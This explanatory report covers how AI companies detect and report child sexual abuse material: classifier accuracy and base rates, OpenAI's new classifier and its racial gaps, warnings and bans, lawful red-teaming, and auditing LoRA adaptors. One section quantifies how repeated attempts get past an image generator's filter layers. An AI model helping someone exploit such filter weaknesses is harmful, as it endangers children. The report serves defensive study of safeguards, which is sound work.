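A company can't collect CSAM on its own to train a classifier, because possessing it is a crime in most countries. It needs the help of an organisation such as NCMEC, which can hold the material lawfully and control who has access. Once trained, the classifier doesn't need to store the pictures it checks. *CSAM Detection* describes a classifier that Hive, a content moderation company, offers with Thorn. The software converts a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its visual features, and permanently deletes the original.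 It then uses the embedding to calculate a score between 0 and 1.

The combined method avoids most of the legal difficulty because a developer can train the nudity detector on legal adult pictures and the age estimator on ordinary portraits, and can test each part without handling CSAM. But the method works only if nudity and age are both visible. François and colleagues point out that it can miss abuse images in which the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. A classifier trained on confirmed CSAM can learn other signs of abuse.

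Errors in the two parts also compound. Suppose the nudity detector recognises 95% of the relevant pictures and the age estimator recognises 90% of the children. If their mistakes are independent, the combination catches about 86% of the abuse images that show a naked child (0.95 × 0.90). It may catch none of the abuse images that don't.

The combined method can raise a false alarm even when both parts are right. A family photograph of a toddler in the bath shows both a child and nudity, but it isn't abusive. A classifier trained on confirmed CSAM and enough harmless family pictures has a chance of learning the difference.

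These are good reasons to prefer training on real CSAM, but customers have had few measurements to check them against. François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM. Thorn's and Google's make up the overwhelming majority of those that platforms say they use. An engineer choosing between products typically can't find out which method a supplier uses.

### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

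On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier trained on confirmed abuse material. Rodriguez and colleagues report that NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases to train and evaluate the classifier. The classifier gives a main score for abuse and a separate signal for material that may be AI-generated.

According to OpenAI's developer documentation, an app can get general moderation scores with a model's answer, but it has to send images to the CSAM classifier in a separate request. A developer who wants to check every generated image therefore has to build that step into the app.

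OpenAI's model card separates offline from online evaluation. Offline evaluation uses a fixed collection of pictures whose correct labels are known, such as NCMEC's case data. It is better for measuring recall, because the testers know how many abusive pictures the collection contains. Online evaluation uses the pictures that people actually upload, so it gives a better idea of how many false alarms reviewers will face.

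Offline results can be too optimistic because the same abuse pictures circulate for decades, so copies of one picture may end up in both the training and the test data. The classifier is then tested partly on pictures it was trained on. The usual remedy is to remove such copies, which is called deduplication, and the model card has a section on it.

The other problem, which is harder to fix, is that past cases contain only the abuse that somebody noticed and reported. If people and software have tended to overlook a certain kind of image, it will be rare in both the training and the test data, so the test won't reveal the gap. Images from the latest generators may also look different from those in older cases.

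### Why most flags can be wrong

ROOST highlights the model card's explanation of why precision can differ greatly between a test collection and real uploads. The main reason is that abuse images are very rare among ordinary uploads. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose people upload 10 million pictures to a service, and 100 of the pictures are abusive. The company's classifier catches 85% of the abusive pictures (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones, or one in 10,000 (its false-positive rate).

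| | Abusive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 1,000 | 1,085 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 9,998,900 | 9,998,915 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier finds 85 of the 100 abusive pictures but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore about 8%, since only 85 of its about 1,085 flags are correct.

If *p* is the share of all pictures that are abusive, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, then

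precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

If the company now tests the same classifier on 5,000 abusive and 5,000 harmless pictures, the classifier correctly flags 4,250 and wrongly flags at most about one, so its precision is more than 99.9%. The classifier hasn't changed, but *p* has risen from one in 100,000 to one in two.

The example's rate of 10 abusive files per million is plausible. Thorn (2025) reports in a case study that staff at GIPHY, a library of short animations, deleted an average of 100 CSAM files a year between 2019 and 2021. GIPHY now runs some form of proactive moderation on one to two million animations a month. If those figures came from the same period, they would imply about 4 to 8 abusive files per million. But they come from different years, and GIPHY relied on user reports when it deleted those files, so it probably missed some.

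A precision of 8% would still be useful to the company. Its reviewers would have to check 1,085 pictures instead of 10 million, which would take about 18 hours at one minute each. But if the company automatically banned or reported every flagged user, it could accuse about 1,000 innocent people. According to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), OpenAI says a score alone can't establish that an image is abusive and that trained people need to review it.

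### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images uploaded to ChatGPT. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find roughly the same number of abusive ones, Newsroom America reported. OpenAI had previously said it used Thorn's classifier on uploads, so that may be the existing tool.

The claim that flagged images were about twice as likely to be abusive follows from the other two results. If the old tool flagged *N* images and *A* of them were abusive, its precision was *A* / *N*. The new one flags 0.52*N* images and still finds about *A* abusive ones, so its precision is

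*A* / 0.52*N* = 1.92 × *A* / *N*.

For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 300 were abusive, its precision was 30%. The new tool would flag 520 images and still find about 300 abusive ones, raising precision to about 58% and cutting false alarms from 700 to about 220.

The estimate also implies that at least about half of the images the old tool flagged were harmless. The old tool and the new classifier found about the same number of abusive images, so the 48% of flags that disappeared must have been mostly false alarms. The new classifier's precision could be anywhere up to 100%, because OpenAI's comparison gives only the ratio between the two tools' precision.

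This helps reviewers, who have to look at far fewer innocent pictures, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI finds more abuse. The two tools might each have found 300 of 350 abusive images, or 300 of 3,000. They might also have found partly different images, in which case running both would catch more than either alone.

To measure recall on real uploads, OpenAI would have to know what both tools missed, and random checks are a poor way to find out. In the invented example, 15 abusive pictures are among the nearly 10 million that the classifier did not flag. Someone who looked at 100,000 of these at random would have only about a one in seven chance of finding even one of the 15. Checking pictures that scored just below the threshold, or those that a different detector flags, would be more productive, although either method can still miss images that all the software scores as harmless.

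Three companies tested the classifier before its release:

- **fal**, which runs image and video generators for developers, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM.
- **invideo AI**, a video-making service, said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- **SafetyKit**, which sells content moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

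fal's result is the most informative about precision, and it is much better than the 8% in the example. But it covers only the flags with the highest scores, and a company that runs image generators may see a larger share of abusive pictures than an ordinary photo service. The other 28% aren't necessarily all false alarms either, since a copy of known CSAM would not count as new.

The result from invideo AI is harder to interpret because a ban is a business decision. The company might ban someone for an image that isn't CSAM, or find that several flagged cases belong to one person. SafetyKit's 90% is recall for one kind of material, so it doesn't show how many innocent cartoons the classifier would flag. These numbers can't be averaged, and each of the three companies chose its own material and methods.

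AiSeek notes that the ChatGPT results may not apply to other services. A new customer should therefore have people check a sample of flags at several score levels before choosing a threshold, and may have to repeat this whenever the software changes. OpenAI similarly warns that scores from its general moderation model may need recalibrating after an upgrade.

### Which children the classifier misses

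An overall recall figure can hide large differences between groups of children. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the main signal in OpenAI's classifier detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

Out of 1,000 abuse images in each group, the classifier would miss about 387 of those tagged Black and between 97 and 155 in each of the other groups. An abuse image of a Black child would be two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected.

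Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. Even if the test had included only 100 images tagged Black, the margin of error on that group's result would be about 10 percentage points, less than half of the smallest gap. But the exact size of the gaps is uncertain because the tags are estimates based on US racial categories, which Rodriguez and colleagues note do not measure physical appearance, and because the test images may differ from those that people upload.

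The remedy depends on the cause. If the training data contained too few images of Black children, OpenAI needs more from NCMEC or from other countries' databases. If the classifier recognises these images but gives them slightly lower scores, a lower threshold would catch many of them but also cause more false alarms. Rodriguez and colleagues expect OpenAI to investigate and to show improvement. Until it does, customers could have people review a wider range of scores, but this would help only with images that score just below the threshold.

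ROOST reports that the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children. This may be because harmless pictures of undressed babies are common, so nudity is a less reliable sign of abuse at that age. The weakness is especially worrying because babies and toddlers cannot tell anyone about the abuse, so a picture may be the only evidence that reaches an outsider.

OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video, even though videos made up more than 40% of the AI-generated items the IWF assessed in 2025. A company could run the classifier on individual frames, but each additional frame adds a chance of a false alarm. If the company checked ten frames from each video, with a false-positive rate of 0.01% per frame and independent errors, the software would flag about 0.1% of harmless videos, ten times the rate for single pictures. Frames from one video look alike, so the actual increase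 would probably be smaller. Thorn, Google and Hive all offer classifiers that accept video.

### Independent tests of accuracy

All of OpenAI's figures come from the company or from partners it chose. Its most prominent supporters are not fully independent either. Camille François, who co-wrote both articles on model cards, is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI to connect its own Coop review tool to the classifier. The supporters' praise for OpenAI's openness is reasonable, and they also publicised the racial gap, but neither they nor the partners have rerun OpenAI's tests.

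OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks in its model card. François and colleagues had proposed a way to run them in April 2026. An organisation such as NCMEC or the IWF would keep a collection of verified CSAM on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive results broken down by type of content, demographic group and origin, without access to the images.

Such a test would let customers compare OpenAI's classifier with Thorn's and Google's. Its organisers should report recall and the false-positive rate instead of precision alone, because precision depends on how many abusive images they include. They would also need a very large number of harmless pictures, which are legal to collect. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a million harmless pictures would produce about 100 false alarms, but 10,000 would produce only about one, which is too few to tell a good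 classifier from a mediocre one.

Some companies may fear that offenders would exploit published weaknesses. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that companies should use several layers of protection instead of relying on secrecy. They're right when the published figure is overall recall or a gap between racial groups. Customers can respond to such figures with more human review, but offenders can't use them to work out whether a particular picture will get through.

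ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, led by Rebecca Portnoff, who co-wrote Thorn's progress report on the AI companies. She knows the field well, but ROOST distributes OpenAI's tool and Thorn sells a competing one, so the study will be most convincing if ROOST publishes the methods and the results for every product.

### Is the child in the picture real?

Under the blueprint, a company would also label an abuse image's origin as "GenAI confirmed or high confidence", "Suspected GenAI" or "Unknown", to help investigators set priorities. The AI-generation signal in OpenAI's classifier could help companies choose a label for images that come from elsewhere.

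ROOST reports that the model card gives results for both photographic and AI-generated abuse images. Those results measure how well the classifier finds abuse in each kind of image. Distinguishing AI-generated images from photographs is a separate task, and the results don't show how often the classifier mistakes a photograph for an AI-generated image.

These mistakes depend on how common AI images are, just as precision depends on how common abuse is. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a signal recognises 90% of AI-generated abuse images but wrongly marks 5% of photographs as AI, and two companies, a file-sharing site and an image generator, each find 1,000 abuse images.

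| | File-sharing site | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images | 20 | 500 |
| Photographs | 980 | 500 |
| AI-generated images marked as AI | 18 | 450 |
| Photographs wrongly marked as AI | 49 | 25 |
| Share of marked images that are photographs | 73% | 5% |

At the file-sharing site, most images marked as AI would be photographs of real children. The site would also report 67 AI-generated images when it had only 20, which would distort the statistics that OpenAI hopes the labels will support. The image generator could use the same signal with far fewer problems. If both companies labelled the same score "high confidence", the label would mean something quite different in each company's reports.

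A company should require much stronger evidence for the label "GenAI confirmed" than for "Suspected GenAI", and use "Unknown" when it has little evidence. Labelling real abuse material as AI-generated can leave a child in danger, while mistaking AI-generated material for real mainly wastes investigators' time.

A child may need help even when a picture is correctly labelled as AI, because it may be an altered photograph of a real child. Police who gave every AI-labelled file the lowest priority would overlook these victims.

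### What provenance marks can add

A classifier estimates a picture's origin from its appearance, whereas provenance marks come from the tool that made the picture. Besides watermarks, the main kind of provenance mark is signed metadata, usually in the C2PA format.

C2PA is an open technical standard named after the industry group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A generator that uses it attaches a record to each picture showing which tool created the picture and when. It also calculates a fingerprint of the picture and signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone who receives the file can use a matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the picture has changed since. But the record is separate from the visible image, and many websites discard it when they process an upload.

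A watermark is part of the image, so it can survive some ordinary processing that removes metadata, but a company may need the developer's detector to read it.

A valid mark could justify the label "GenAI confirmed", but it shows only that someone used an AI tool. If someone uses an AI editor to sharpen a photograph of real abuse, the new file may carry a genuine mark. The label would be accurate, but an investigator would be wrong to conclude from it that the child was invented. A C2PA record can list the source pictures, so it may reveal that the image began as a photograph, which a watermark usually can't do.

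Investigators can infer very little from the absence of a mark. The picture may be a photograph, a website may have removed its metadata, or the picture may come from a generator that adds no marks, as is the case with most open-weight models.

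## What happens when a user keeps trying?

A filter that stops more than 99% of individual attempts can still fail against someone who makes a hundred of them. In OpenAI's April 2026 test of its image generator, 27 of 3,112 attempts in instant mode (0.87%) produced a violating image that both filter layers missed. If every attempt has this chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

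1 − (1 − 0.0087)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 58%.

The chance is about 8% after 10 attempts and reaches 50% after about 80.

These assumptions are only roughly true. The 0.87% covers every category of forbidden image, and the rate for CSAM could be lower or higher. One person's attempts are also not independent, because they may learn from each refusal and do better, or repeat the same request and keep hitting the same filter. Success rates also differ between people. If one person in ten succeeded in 8.7% of attempts and the other nine never succeeded, the average would still be 0.87%, but after 100 attempts only about 10% of these people would have obtained an image, instead of 58%.

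The calculation also assumes that nobody stops the user. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, and the company permanently stops the user after a failed attempt with probability *d*, the chance that the user ever succeeds is

*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*d*).

With *r* at 0.87% and *d* at 10%, this is about 8%, however persistent the user is. A company that halved its filters' failure rate but never stopped users from trying again would only cut the chance of success in 100 attempts from 58% to 35%. Even a mediocre system for noticing repeated attempts can therefore reduce the chance of success more than a much better filter, as long as the user can't easily come back with a new account.

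### Detecting a pattern

A company has to look beyond the latest message to notice repeated attempts. OpenAI said in 2025 that it combined checks on individual prompts with "context-aware classifiers" and abuse monitoring. Such a classifier can judge a message together with the earlier conversation. For example, "Continue the scene" is a harmful request if the previous chapter sexualises a child, even though it would be harmless after a chapter about a picnic.

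A simple monitoring system might alert a reviewer after an account makes three flagged requests in a month. A better one would give more weight to serious requests and let old flags expire. The company should count attempts even when they produce harmless images, as most of the deliberate attempts in the April test did. A record of blocked images alone would miss those attempts.

Waiting for several flags also protects innocent users from random errors. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, someone who sends 1,000 messages a month has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 1 in 6,500 chance of three or more. But many errors aren't random. A survivor who writes about their abuse every evening could collect flags faster than an offender who tries once. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on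 how AI systems should respond when someone discloses abuse, to be provided by the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse.

Some people return with a new account after a ban. OpenAI's investigations team looks for them, but a company that relies on weak clues, such as a shared device, may ban an offender's relatives.

### From refusal to ban

A company can respond to an attempt with increasing severity: refuse the request, slow the user down, show a warning, suspend the account temporarily, close it, and report the user. In September 2025 OpenAI described a system with almost no steps between refusing a request and closing the account. It said it reported all instances of CSAM to NCMEC, "including uploads and requests", and immediately banned the accounts. The warnings it announced in November 2026 added intermediate steps.

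| Conduct | OpenAI's response in September 2025 | Response since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading CSAM | Immediate ban and report | Probably the same |
| Asking ChatGPT to generate CSAM | Immediate ban and report | Unclear; some first attempts may lead to a warning instead |
| Trying to find abusive material | Not listed separately, but requests for CSAM led to a ban and report | Warning, removal of the conversation and a 24-hour pause |
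| Sexualised stories or roleplay about minors | Ban, plus a report if apparent CSAM was involved | Unclear |
| Violating the rules again after a warning | Rarely relevant, since the first violation led to a ban | Longer restrictions, then possible closure or a report to the authorities |
| Returning after a ban | Investigators look for new accounts | Probably the same |

The rule on uploads probably remains because US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM, so a warning can't replace the report. OpenAI also presents the new measures as building on its existing work to detect, block and report abuse.

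OpenAI's treatment of requests is less clear. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) describes the warnings as a response to prompts seeking material that sexualises children, which could include a request to generate it. OpenAI can't both ban someone for a first request and suspend them for only 24 hours. The most likely explanation is that it now sorts requests by seriousness, immediately banning users for clear attempts to produce CSAM and warning them for vaguer ones. Neither news report explains how OpenAI distinguishes the two. OpenAI should publish the general rule, since lawmakers and users need to know which conduct leads to a report, and publishing it would give offenders little help.

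Treating first attempts more leniently gives people more chances to succeed. If OpenAI detected every attempt and banned people after the first, the chance of success in the example above would be 0.87%, compared with about 2.6% if it banned them after the third. A 24-hour pause after each attempt would also slow people down considerably, since 100 attempts would take more than three months.

A mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken ban or report, so OpenAI can act on weaker evidence. A company that bans and reports people immediately has to be very sure, so it may ignore doubtful cases. Warning people first lets the company intervene earlier and offer help to someone who hasn't yet done anything worse. Newsroom America reports that specialist support stays available during the pause.

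According to OpenAI's help page about account restrictions, the new child safety warnings come with an account suspension, unlike ordinary account warnings.

### Do warnings deter people?

OpenAI developed its warnings with several outside advisers. They include the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that runs Stop It Now, an anonymous support service for people worried about their own sexual interest in children. Another adviser, Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania, independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. The news reports don't identify the trial, but their description fits reThink, a project on Pornhub in the UK.

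From February 2021, anyone in the UK who entered a search term associated with CSAM on Pornhub saw a warning that such material is illegal, with a link to Stop It Now. From March 2022, they also saw a chatbot that gave scripted answers and directed them to the same service. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, analysed search data from July 2021 to August 2023, records from the charity that runs Stop It Now, and a sample of the chatbot's conversations. They wrote the evaluation for the IWF, which ran the chatbot with the charity and Pornhub's owner, but two outside funders paid for the evaluation.

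About 2.18 million browsing sessions triggered at least one warning between May 2022 and April 2023. In almost 82% of them, the user saw only one. In 5,637 sessions, about 0.3%, the user kept triggering warnings.

The 82% isn't the share of people the warning deterred, because some would have made only one such search anyway and some of the trigger terms were ambiguous. The researchers had no data from before the warnings began to compare against. They also counted sessions instead of people, so someone with two devices or a private browsing window would appear more than once.

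The project turned the chatbot off for four weeks in the summer of 2023, which gives a better comparison.

| Period | What people saw | Share of searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only, with the chatbot off | 0.088% |

The share was about 20% lower in the first year with the chatbot, and rose by only 9% when the chatbot was off. Both differences were statistically significant. If the chatbot alone had caused the fall, we might expect the share to return to its old level. Other factors may have contributed, including the lasting effect of earlier warnings. The project had also changed the warning's wording twice shortly before turning the chatbot off. The results suggest that the chatbot had a modest effect on searches, but can't show how much the warning itself achieved.

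Few people sought help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information, or about one request for every 1,700 appearances. The charity identified 46 people who seemed to have contacted its helpline because of the project. Some callers panicked about the police and others only wanted to get rid of the warning, but some asked for help to change their behaviour. Interest faded after the first three months, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message.

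These findings give OpenAI a reason to try warnings, but they don't reliably predict how well warnings will work in ChatGPT. Pornhub's users could dismiss the message and watch something else, and those who had searched for CSAM first usually did. ChatGPT's users lose access for a day and may have an account in their own name, which could make the warning a stronger deterrent but could also drive them to another service. Scanlan and colleagues could not tell whether people who stopped searching on Pornhub had stopped altogether, and someone who leaves ChatGPT can turn to an open-weight model that shows no warnings.

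A better support chatbot might help. The scripted chatbot did badly in about half of the typed conversations that the researchers examined. A modern language model could respond more flexibly, but people who have just learned that a company flagged them may not want to confide in its product.

OpenAI could now run a much better study by randomly assigning different warnings to people whose first attempt it detects, then comparing how many try again. Account records would reduce double counting, and every group would still get a refusal and a warning. The study couldn't measure what people do elsewhere.

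### What human review adds, and what it costs

According to OpenAI's 2025 statement, people review content only after a classifier flags possible abuse, and only trained experts on the responsible teams can see it. A reviewer can consider a text's purpose, which software often gets wrong. For example, a school's rules against grooming may use many of the same words as a grooming attempt.

*Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes what may have been this kind of mistake. A developer found their ChatGPT account suspended for child sexual exploitation, although they said they used it only for programming. The suspension email mentioned an earlier warning, which they couldn't find. They suspected that a bot they had built to moderate Discord chats had caused the suspension, because its instructions described what it should delete.

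The story is unverified, and the developer was guessing at the cause. But it shows how an innocent account could look like a persistent offender's. If a bot sends the same instructions with every chat it checks, one misunderstanding can produce hundreds of flags. Requiring three flags before acting would not help, but a person who read the instructions would probably understand them immediately.

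This developer lost access to a tool they used for work. A mistaken report could do far more damage, because it might lead to a police investigation. OpenAI lets people appeal warnings, suspensions and closures, and asks those appealing a warning or closure to explain why it was a mistake. That may be difficult if they don't know which message OpenAI flagged. The new child safety warnings could make it even harder, because OpenAI removes the flagged conversation. OpenAI could help by telling users the date of the message and the rule it appeared to break.

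Innocent people also lose some privacy when reviewers check flagged material. When abuse is rare, most of the pictures reviewers see may be harmless, and many of those would be family photographs. Flagged chatbot conversations may also include a person's account of their own abuse, which they never expected a stranger to read.

Repeatedly looking at abuse can also cause reviewers lasting distress and intrusive memories. OpenAI advises developers to train and support them. A company can also blur pictures, show them in black and white, mute the sound and limit the hours each reviewer spends on such cases. With OpenAI's new classifier, reviewers should see far fewer innocent pictures but just as much abuse.

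### From a flagged account to the police

A man might upload a known abuse photograph and ask ChatGPT to alter it. Hash matching would recognise the file, and ChatGPT would refuse. After a reviewer confirmed the match, OpenAI would close the account and send a report to the CyberTipline. In the blueprint, OpenAI recommends that such a report answer four questions, as far as the company has the information.

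| Question | Information in the report |
|---|---|
| Who? | Account ID, email address and phone number; anything that might identify the victim |
| What? | The file and its hash, the prompt, the type of content, whether it seems AI-generated, and any sign of imminent harm |
| Where? | Whether the case concerns the US; any location data the company may lawfully use |
| When? | When the activity happened, when the company detected and reported it, and the order of events, including repeated attempts |

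OpenAI also recommends including device IDs and IP port numbers. Many customers of a mobile network can share one IP address, and the port number can help the network work out which customer was online. If the report concerns a conversation in which an adult may be grooming a child, OpenAI wants companies to include enough of the chat to make its meaning clear, but not personal data that investigators don't need.

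Missing details can make a report almost useless. Because of them, NCMEC can't tell what the AI did in about half of its AI-related reports for 2025.

NCMEC reviews the report about the man and passes it to a law enforcement agency. If OpenAI finds evidence that he is currently abusing a child, its staff investigate further and send supplemental reports for priority handling. Police may later obtain months of his chats. The first of OpenAI's new tools for investigators helps them search long chat logs and build a timeline, with links to the original messages so they can check its findings.

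OpenAI sent 126,597 reports from January to June 2026, up 69% from 75,027 in the same months of 2025, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Like NCMEC's yearly totals, these counts don't show how much abuse has grown.

The figures also show no sign that OpenAI follows its own advice to combine related files into one report. It reported 126,226 pieces of content in the first half of 2026, almost exactly one per report, about the same ratio as a year earlier. The average could hide combined reports if some reports contain many files and others none. The blueprint also came out only halfway through the period, so the next figures will be a fairer test, but they may be hard to interpret too. If OpenAI now warns some people it would previously have reported, the total could fall even if abuse stays the same.

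A ban from ChatGPT doesn't stop the man from opening an account with another company. OpenAI has therefore joined Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme through which companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation. For example, one company might share an email address linked to a banned account so that others can check whether it appears among their own users. But if every company in the programme automatically banned the Discord developer, one false alarm could shut them out of services they had never misused. Each company should examine its own evidence before acting on a signal.

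### Should a blocked request be a crime?

If the filters work, the man in the example never gets his altered picture. He could still face prosecution for possessing the original, but someone who types only a request has no illegal image for police to find. OpenAI's blueprint recommends covering such people with laws against attempts to produce, solicit, upload or distribute CSAM, including by altering an image or generating a new one. Without such laws, better filters could make some offenders harder to prosecute.

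One objection to OpenAI's proposal is that it punishes people for words. Someone may type a request out of curiosity, as a bad joke, or to test the filter, and a short prompt often doesn't show which. Supporters can reply that a prompt is also an instruction, which would produce an illegal image if the filter failed. The law often punishes people who try to commit a crime and fail, and OpenAI limits its proposal to intentional attempts.

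This reply is convincing when the evidence of intent is strong. Someone who sees a clear warning, waits out a suspension and then asks again for a sexual image of a child can hardly claim to have misunderstood. A single ambiguous prompt is much weaker evidence, and even a long record of refusals may come from a badly understood bot. Prosecutors should therefore have to show what the person was trying to make, not just how many times a classifier flagged their prompts.

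The blueprint also doesn't specify whether asking for a sexual story about an invented child would count as an attempt to produce CSAM. A state could avoid many disputes by limiting the new offence to images and video, and companies could still ban people who request such stories.

Critics may also object to the surveillance needed to find these attempts, since software has to check everyone's messages and the company has to keep a record of the ones it flags. OpenAI's limits on human review partly address this objection, but they don't prevent a classifier from flagging an innocent user or police from later requesting the record. OpenAI received 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, including 146 for content. It sent about 160 times as many reports to NCMEC, so people worried about what police learn from chatbots should pay at least as much attention to the company's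 own reporting as to government requests.

A company needs some monitoring to recognise repeated attempts, but it doesn't need to keep everything. For doubtful cases, it could store the date and category of a flag instead of the whole conversation, and delete that record if nothing similar happens within a few months. It would need to preserve the full evidence once a reviewer decides to make a report.

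Police will rarely be able to enforce a new law against attempts when people run open-weight models at home, because no company sees their prompts. Police would usually learn of a failed attempt only if they had already seized the computer for another reason.

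## How can safeguards be tested when the test material is illegal?

For most harms, a company can test its image generator by requesting prohibited images and counting how many the generator produces, as OpenAI did with Images 2.0. If it tested for CSAM this way, every safeguard failure would create an illegal image, and the testers could face prosecution.

### What US law forbids

Section 2252A of title 18 of the US Code bans possessing or distributing "child pornography", the statute's term for CSAM. Under section 2256, the term includes computer-generated images that look just like a real minor, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child. Section 1466A covers other artificial images, such as drawings, if they are obscene. According to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, Congress included the obscenity requirement because the Supreme Court had struck down a broader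 ban on virtual child pornography in 2002.

Pfefferkorn (2024) notes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM. Testers can't rely on this protection because they don't know in advance what the model will generate. An image might resemble a real child from the training data, and only a court can decide whether it is obscene.

Neither law has a general exemption for safety testing. Section 2252A offers a defence to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them. That helps a person who comes across CSAM by accident, but not a company that runs thousands of deliberate tests. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) likewise finds no federal protection for companies or researchers who test whether models can generate CSAM.

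Even a test that produces no CSAM may be legally risky. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, write that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the US, whatever the person's intent and whether or not the attempt succeeds. In 2025, OpenAI similarly described red teaming with CSAM as illegal, "even simulated". An engineer at Thorn was less certain, telling Mithani that the organisation would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. A prosecutor might well decline to charge a company for honest tests, but the company would be relying on the prosecutor's discretion.

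Testing text carries much less legal risk than testing images because sections 2256 and 1466A cover only visual depictions. A company can ask its chatbot for a sexual story about a child and record whether it refuses, without creating an illegal image, though general obscenity law can still apply to writing. This difference probably explains why OpenAI asks the federal government to protect "image-based" red teaming in particular.

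British law is stricter about text. It already bans possessing written advice on how to abuse children, so a chatbot that fails a test in Britain might produce an illegal document.

### What lawful tests can show

A company can check whether its model draws children and whether it draws naked adults, without combining the two. A model that draws both may be able to combine them, but the test doesn't show how easily. Two models could get identical results even if one refuses every abusive request and the other complies with one in five.

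A reassuring test result can also mislead, because a model that rarely draws a recognisable child may still be able to do so. Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for the forbidden combination. Such substitutes show whether a model can combine two subjects, but not whether its safeguards recognise sexual abuse.

A company can disconnect the image generator, send abusive requests to the chat model and text filter, and count how many would have got through. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* recommends that testers imitate offenders' actual behaviour, including in several languages, while staying within the law. Such tests can measure refusals and text filters well, but they can't show what the generator would have drawn or whether the filter on finished images would have stopped it.

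A company can have its image filter tested on confirmed abuse material at NCMEC, much as OpenAI did with its new classifier. Mithani reports that NCMEC is the only organisation the federal government has authorised to handle CSAM. This kind of test measures how well the filter recognises existing images, but not how often a generator produces new ones. Relying on an outside organisation is also slow. When one of Thorn's classifiers performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are legally allowed to view the images.

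These tests can be combined to estimate the worst case. An abusive image reaches the user only if the request passes the text safeguards, the generator draws something abusive, and the image filter misses it. If the probabilities of these steps are *p*, *q* and *m*, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

*p* × *q* × *m*.

A company can measure *p*, the share of abusive requests that pass the text safeguards, with image output switched off. It can estimate *m*, the share of abusive images that the image filter misses, with NCMEC's help. It can't lawfully measure *q*, the share of passed requests for which the generator draws an abusive image, but *q* is at most 1. Suppose 200 of 1,000 abusive requests pass the text safeguards, and the image filter misses 10% of confirmed AI-generated CSAM. Then no more than about 2% of attempts should succeed (0.2 × 1 × 0.1). If *q* is actually one in twenty,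 the true rate is 0.1%.

Even this upper limit holds only if NCMEC's images resemble what the generator would produce. If the requests that pass the text safeguards lead to unusual images and the filter misses 30% of those, the limit rises to 6%. Lawful tests can therefore rule out a disastrous failure rate, but they can't distinguish a good system from an adequate one.

Few companies publish how they test their safeguards. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but the company has not detailed its approach. Companies may withhold details because fully describing their methods could expose them to legal trouble.

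### Auditing a model without generating anything

Researchers have also found a way to examine a model's internal workings instead of its pictures. It applies to LoRA adaptors, small files that specialise an open-weight model in a particular style, person or subject. Offenders make and exchange adaptors for CSAM, sometimes of a particular child. A hosting platform needs to recognise such a file before anyone downloads it, but can't generate a sample to check.

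Suriyakumar and colleagues, who include researchers from MIT and Thorn, call their method Gaussian probing. It works as follows:

1. The software adds the adaptor to its base model and feeds the model random noise, without any prompt. Image generators normally start from such noise and gradually turn it into a picture.
2. It records how the model's internal layers respond at each step, but never converts the result into a picture.
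3. It repeats this with many noise samples and averages the responses. The average is a list of numbers describing how the adaptor changes the model's behaviour.
4. A classifier trained on adaptors whose purpose is already known uses those numbers to predict whether the new one is harmful.

The researchers first trained 1,000 adaptors on harmless pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. They varied the training settings so that the classifier couldn't just learn, for example, that pornographic adaptors tend to be larger. They then tested the method on real CSAM adaptors, which they accessed through authorised organisations. It identified these with 100% accuracy, according to the WebWire press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*.

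A perfect score is stronger evidence when the test covers more adaptors. If the method caught all 50 harmful adaptors in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 6%. False alarms matter too, because users of the hosting site CivitAI train hundreds of thousands of adaptors a month. A false-positive rate of 1% would flag 2,000 of every 200,000 harmless ones. This might be acceptable if a flag led only to a closer look, but not if the platform reported every flagged uploader to the police.

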